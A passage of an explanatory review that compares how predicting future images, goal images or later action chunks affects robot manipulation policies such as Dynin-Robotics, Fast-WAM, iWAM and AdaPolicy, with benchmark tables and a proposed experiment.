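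Another possibility is that the next frame connects the distant goal to the immediate movement. The goal image shows the fruit in its final place, which gives little information about how to move the gripper now. The network can use that image to predict a next frame that is a small step closer to the goal, then choose actions that fit that step. Without a goal image, the next frame comes from the same information that the policy already has. SuSIE's results fit this idea, since pictures of the next stage helped more than a photo of the finished task. However, the next frame in Dynin-Robotics looks almost the same as the current one, so it can't show much progress toward the goal.

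Goal-guided reranking changes only some uncertain tokens in the default mode's action chunks, yet its shifted score was 9.5 points higher. Reranking without a goal image gained only 0.6 points over action-only decoding. Many of the default mode's failures may therefore have been small errors of movement. Alternatively, small changes may have added up over many chunks until the arm went to a different object. Recordings of the failed attempts would help show which happened.

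The extra image tokens could also affect the network's calculation regardless of what they show. Giving the network a scrambled picture of the same size would test this.

### How close the predicted pictures are

Lee and colleagues also evaluated the predicted pictures directly. They tested the pretrained network, before post-training, on recordings from the validation set of DROID, one of the pretraining datasets.

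They compared each predicted picture with the recorded one using three measures:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) depends on the average squared difference between pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is that average, PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE). Higher is better, and ten points more means a tenth of the squared error.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and patterns in small areas. Identical pictures score 1.
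- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures. Identical pictures score 0, so lower is better.

The table includes BAGEL, a general model that understands and generates images, and MMaDA-VLA, the earlier masked-diffusion policy.

| Prediction | Source of the picture | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
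| Next frame | Copy of the last frame | 31.07 | 0.953 | 0.013 |
| Next frame | Dynin-Robotics | 20.79 | 0.573 | 0.299 |
| Next frame | BAGEL | 19.31 | 0.641 | 0.157 |
| Next frame | MMaDA-VLA | 17.72 | 0.533 | 0.232 |
| Next frame | Random frame | 8.94 | 0.155 | 0.665 |
| Goal image | BAGEL | 13.48 | 0.501 | 0.363 |
| Goal image | Dynin-Robotics | 10.71 | 0.283 | 0.472 |

Copying the last frame scored better than Dynin-Robotics on all three measures. The difference in PSNR means the model's predictions had roughly ten times as much squared error as the copied frame. BAGEL's goal images were also closer to the recorded ones than Dynin-Robotics's on every measure, but each model did better on some of the next-frame measures.

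Copying does so well because very little changes between two consecutive frames. If 2% of the pixels change, each by 0.2, a copy of the old frame gets all of those pixels wrong, but its average squared error is only 0.0008 (0.02 × 0.2²), for a PSNR of 31.0. A model that predicts the movement perfectly but makes every pixel 0.09 too bright gets a PSNR of 20.9, although its picture contains the information a robot needs, which the copy lacks. These two invented examples score almost exactly the same as the real copied frames and the Dynin-Robotics predictions, respectively.

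The image tokenizer may account for part of the gap. Converting a picture into tokens and back loses detail, even if the network predicts every token correctly. Lee and colleagues don't report how a real next frame would score after the same conversion. The policy uses the tokens directly, so detail lost in the final conversion to pixels would not affect the arm.

None of this shows that the predictions are good. A model could score high by reproducing the table or low by blurring it, whether or not it has learned what an action does. Scoring only the pixels that changed would be more informative, as would giving the model a different action and checking whether the gripper in the predicted frame moves accordingly.

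Goal images are harder to score, because a picture loses points if it shows the apple in a different part of the bowl than the recording does, even though the task is complete. A better measure would be the share of pictures that show the correct object in the correct place. Comparing the predicted pictures with a copy of the first frame would also help, because most of the scene should stay the same throughout.

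The network that made these pictures also still produced inaccurate actions. On the same recordings, only 33% of its action values were within 0.1 of the recorded value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Post-training may have improved both its actions and its pictures, but the paper reports no image scores for the post-trained versions. The VLABench results came from a different version of the network, so the DROID scores can't explain them.

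### Predicting the future in training or at run time

Image prediction could help a robot in two ways. Training to predict images may teach the network how objects move, even if it never generates an image while controlling the arm. The generated image may also provide useful information at run time. Most systems predict images both during training and at run time, so their overall scores can't separate the two effects.

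Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, tried to separate them. "WAM" stands for world action model, a policy that learns to predict future images as well as actions. The team combined a 5-billion-parameter video generator with a 1-billion-parameter action network and trained four versions:

- Fast-WAM learns to predict video but generates none at run time. During training, its action tokens can't use the future frames, so the policy learns to work without them.
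- The joint version generates the video and the actions together.
- The video-first version generates the video and then works out the actions from it.
- The version without video training has the same design as Fast-WAM but learns only to produce actions.

The team tested them on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two arms.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 97.6% |
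| Joint | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video-first | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Without video training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing video prediction from training lowered scores by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. Removing it only at run time changed scores by about a point in either direction. When a real robot folded towels, the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time. The video-first version had the highest success rate of the four versions, but it took 810 milliseconds to compute its actions, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly through what the network learns from it during training.

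The RoboTwin averages hide large differences between tasks. Averaged over the two test conditions, Fast-WAM succeeded 93.5% of the time at pressing a stapler and the video-first version 53.5%. At placing a can in a basket, the success rates were 70% and 32.5%. Without these two tasks, the video-first version would lead by about one percentage point. Generating video seems to have hurt badly on a few tasks and helped slightly on many others.

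Yuan and colleagues also used a different design from the Dynin-Robotics test. They trained a separate network for each version, so every policy was used as it had been trained. In the Dynin-Robotics test, Lee and colleagues changed the decoding of one finished network, and joint denoising used a kind of sequence that was absent from its training. A result from one design may not hold for the other.

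### Unfamiliar scenes

Both of Fast-WAM's simulated benchmarks resemble its training data. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (November 2026) repeated the comparison in less familiar conditions, using the same 5-billion-parameter video generator and an action network of the same size. They trained the policies on DROID recordings and tested them on three simulated and three real tasks, all in places that did not appear in training.

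| What the policy uses | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the current image (Fast-WAM) | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| A generated video | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Features from one pass of the video model (iWAM) | 93.3% | not reported |
| The same, with a faster action generator | 91.7% | 85.0% |

On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the policy with generated video scored only about one point higher than Fast-WAM. In unfamiliar surroundings, Fast-WAM often picked up objects not mentioned in the instruction, or stopped trying to pick up the right object after missing it once. In a real-world task that required putting three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM put in at least one block in 80% of attempts but never put in all three.

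LIBERO-PRO falls between these extremes. It changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself. When the team trained the video and action parts together, the policy with generated video averaged 51.6% across these changes, and Fast-WAM averaged 44.5%. With reworded instructions, the policy with generated video scored 96.3% and Fast-WAM 83.7%. Training the video part first and then freezing it reduced that 12.6-point gap to 3.3 points. Some of Fast-WAM's weakness with language may come from action training overwriting what the video model had learned.

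The third approach in the DROID table, iWAM, uses information about the future without generating a picture. A video generator normally needs many passes to turn random noise into one particular future. Kapoor and colleagues trained theirs to predict the combined result of many small steps, so a single pass is enough to indicate which future the noise would become. The policy uses the network's internal features from that pass.

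To train the policy, the team started from the recorded future, found the noise that would generate it, and used the features for that noise, so that the features matched the actions the policy had to learn. With unrelated noise, success in the DROID simulation was below 3%, because the features could describe one way of doing the task while the recording showed another. Training with unrelated noise still gave 98.8% success on LIBERO, whose demonstrations are so similar that almost any predicted future matches them.

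If these results hold up, a policy may need to select one possible future but may not need to generate an image of it. LAWA, the system in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026), similarly predicts a compact series of intended changes instead of future frames and uses it to guide the actions.

The lack of a predicted future can't by itself explain Fast-WAM's 9.2% success rate in the simulated DROID tests, though, because π0.5 predicts no images and still succeeded in 65.0% of attempts. The policies with video features also used a technique that strengthens the influence of the instruction, and Fast-WAM has no equivalent. This could account for part of the difference, since many of Fast-WAM's failures involved ignoring the instruction. The real tests had 60 attempts per method, so iWAM's five-point lead over generated video amounts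 to three successes.

The comparison suggests that a picture would be most likely to matter for Dynin-Robotics when instructions are shifted. Its best modes gained 5.9 and 6.3 points with shifted instructions but only 3.8 and 3.1 with direct ones. The difference is in the same direction as in the DROID tests, but on a much smaller scale.

### Foresight from the next actions

Yang, Su and colleagues (October 2026) ask in *AdaPolicy* whether a policy needs to predict images at all, even in training. They use the robot's own later actions to teach the policy to look ahead.

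The policy produces an action chunk together with an internal summary of the situation. A second copy of the action network receives only this summary and has to predict the following chunk. It can succeed only if the summary contains information about how things will stand after the current chunk. The training loss adds the two errors, with a weight γ of 0.5 or 0.8 on the second:

L = L_current + γ · L_next

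The second network is updated by slowly moving its parameters toward those of the main network, not by learning from its own errors, so training can reduce the error on the next chunk only by improving the summary. The team removes the second network after training, so the method adds no computing time on the robot.

| Test | Same policy without next-chunk prediction | AdaPolicy |
|---|---|---|
| Six real tasks | 77.0% | 86.3% |
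| LIBERO | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| MetaWorld, 50 simulated tasks | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| RoboTwin, 50 tasks in clean scenes | 64.4% | 84.9% |

On MetaWorld, a version that learned to predict features of the future camera image reached only 68.8%. On ten RoboTwin tasks, the same method came closer to AdaPolicy, scoring 69.8% against 72.4%, and 61.0% against 61.8% when both used a different image network. The advantage of predicting actions over predicting image features therefore varies widely.

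Part of the gain comes from training on more actions. Making the ordinary policy predict 16 actions at once instead of eight raised its MetaWorld score to 74.3%, a gain about half as large as AdaPolicy's. Predicting 24 lowered the score to 60.4%. The rest of AdaPolicy's gain seems to depend on the summary. When the researchers stopped the next-chunk error from influencing the main network, the benefit disappeared and success fell to 67.7%.

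They also tested whether a simple linear formula could be trained to predict an object's future position from the summary. On a RoboTwin stacking task, the average error was 9.5 pixels for AdaPolicy, 15.8 for the ordinary policy and 14.1 for the version that predicted image features. AdaPolicy had learned something about where objects would go without having to predict images of them.

The method's success rate on the ten RoboTwin tasks ranged from 59.6% to 72.4%, depending on how quickly the second network followed the first. The ordinary policy scored 63.8%. Yang and colleagues compared the method with predicting image features, but not with generating a goal image at run time. Their results challenge the idea that foresight has to come from images, but don't show that a goal image would add nothing.

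### Checking an action before carrying it out

The case for prediction at run time is stronger when the robot uses it to compare actions. The planning mode of *Cosmos Policy* does this, and it raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks. *Cosmos Policy* also tests whether the predicted scene itself is useful by comparing two versions. One predicted the scene after each candidate action chunk and estimated that scene's value, while the other estimated the value directly from the current scene and the candidate. Both learned from the same recorded attempts, and the version that predicted scenes did better overall.

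The researchers suggest that predicting the scene makes better use of limited data because the model can draw on what it has learned about how objects move. To get this result, the system predicted the future scene three times for every candidate and estimated the value of each prediction five times. Even with a separate chip for each candidate, computing a chunk of actions took longer than the two seconds the chunk lasted. The team also tested only starting arrangements it had chosen for their difficulty.

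Dynin-Robotics has no such estimate of value, so the small gain from its ordinary reranking is weak evidence against planning in general.

Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, a company co-founded by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, suggested a similar division of work in a talk in Seoul in October, in which a fast vision-language-action model proposes several actions and a world model checks the likely result of each. 김 (2026) reports the talk for ZDNet Korea in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (roughly, "Yann LeCun's AMI Labs gives robots the ability to predict the future").

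Garrido also described an earlier study in which planning at two levels raised a robot arm's success rate at picking up and moving objects from 0% to 70%. One world model chose intermediate goals, such as reaching the object or lifting it, and another worked out the movements for each. The method that scored 0% planned the whole task at once. The study is therefore evidence for intermediate goals more than for world models, and it agrees with SuSIE's results. Garrido acknowledged that prediction errors can build up over a long task and that planning takes a lot of computation.

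The South Korean company Maum AI reported that PonderPounce-WM, which adds a world model to its robot model PonderPounce, scored 67.42% on the RoboMME benchmark. PonderPounce had scored 60.83% in September (정, 2026, *마음AI, 로봇에 '미래 예측' 더해 성공률 경신…연내 인간 수준 도전*, roughly "Maum AI adds 'future prediction' to robots and breaks its success record, aiming for human level this year"). The company evaluated both models itself, and other changes made between them may have contributed to the 6.59-point increase. The comparison also doesn't show whether the world model helped through training or through predictions at run time.

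### An experiment that would separate the views

A decisive experiment would vary image prediction in training and at run time independently, and repeat the comparison in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

The Seoul team could train two versions of Dynin-Robotics on the same number of action examples and train only one of them to predict images as well. Both would sometimes receive a goal image as input during training, so both would learn to use one. Because the existing pretraining already includes image prediction, a strict test would have to repeat pretraining too. A third version could learn to predict the next action chunk instead of images, as AdaPolicy does.

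Each version would then attempt the same tasks under four conditions:

1. It receives no goal image.
2. It receives a goal image generated by the version trained on image prediction.
3. It receives a real image of the completed task.
4. It receives an image of the task completed with the wrong object.

If every version used the same generated images, differences in how well they generate images would not affect the comparison. The tests would cover familiar instructions, indirect wording and new scenes, with both ordinary goal-guided decoding and joint denoising.

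If Yuan and colleagues are right, training on images should raise success even without a goal image, and adding one should make little difference. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a goal image should help more as the scenes become less familiar. If AdaPolicy's approach is sufficient, the version trained on later actions should do as well as the one trained on images.

Giving the policy a real image of the finished task would show how much better pictures could help, while a wrong image would test whether the policy uses the picture's content. If the instruction is to put an apple in the bowl and the picture shows a banana there, a policy that relies on the picture should reach for the banana. If it still picks the apple just as often, any benefit from the picture must come from something other than identifying the target.

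The test would need about 1,100 attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.9 points, the gain from goal-guided joint denoising. That is practical in simulation, where no one has to reset the objects by hand.
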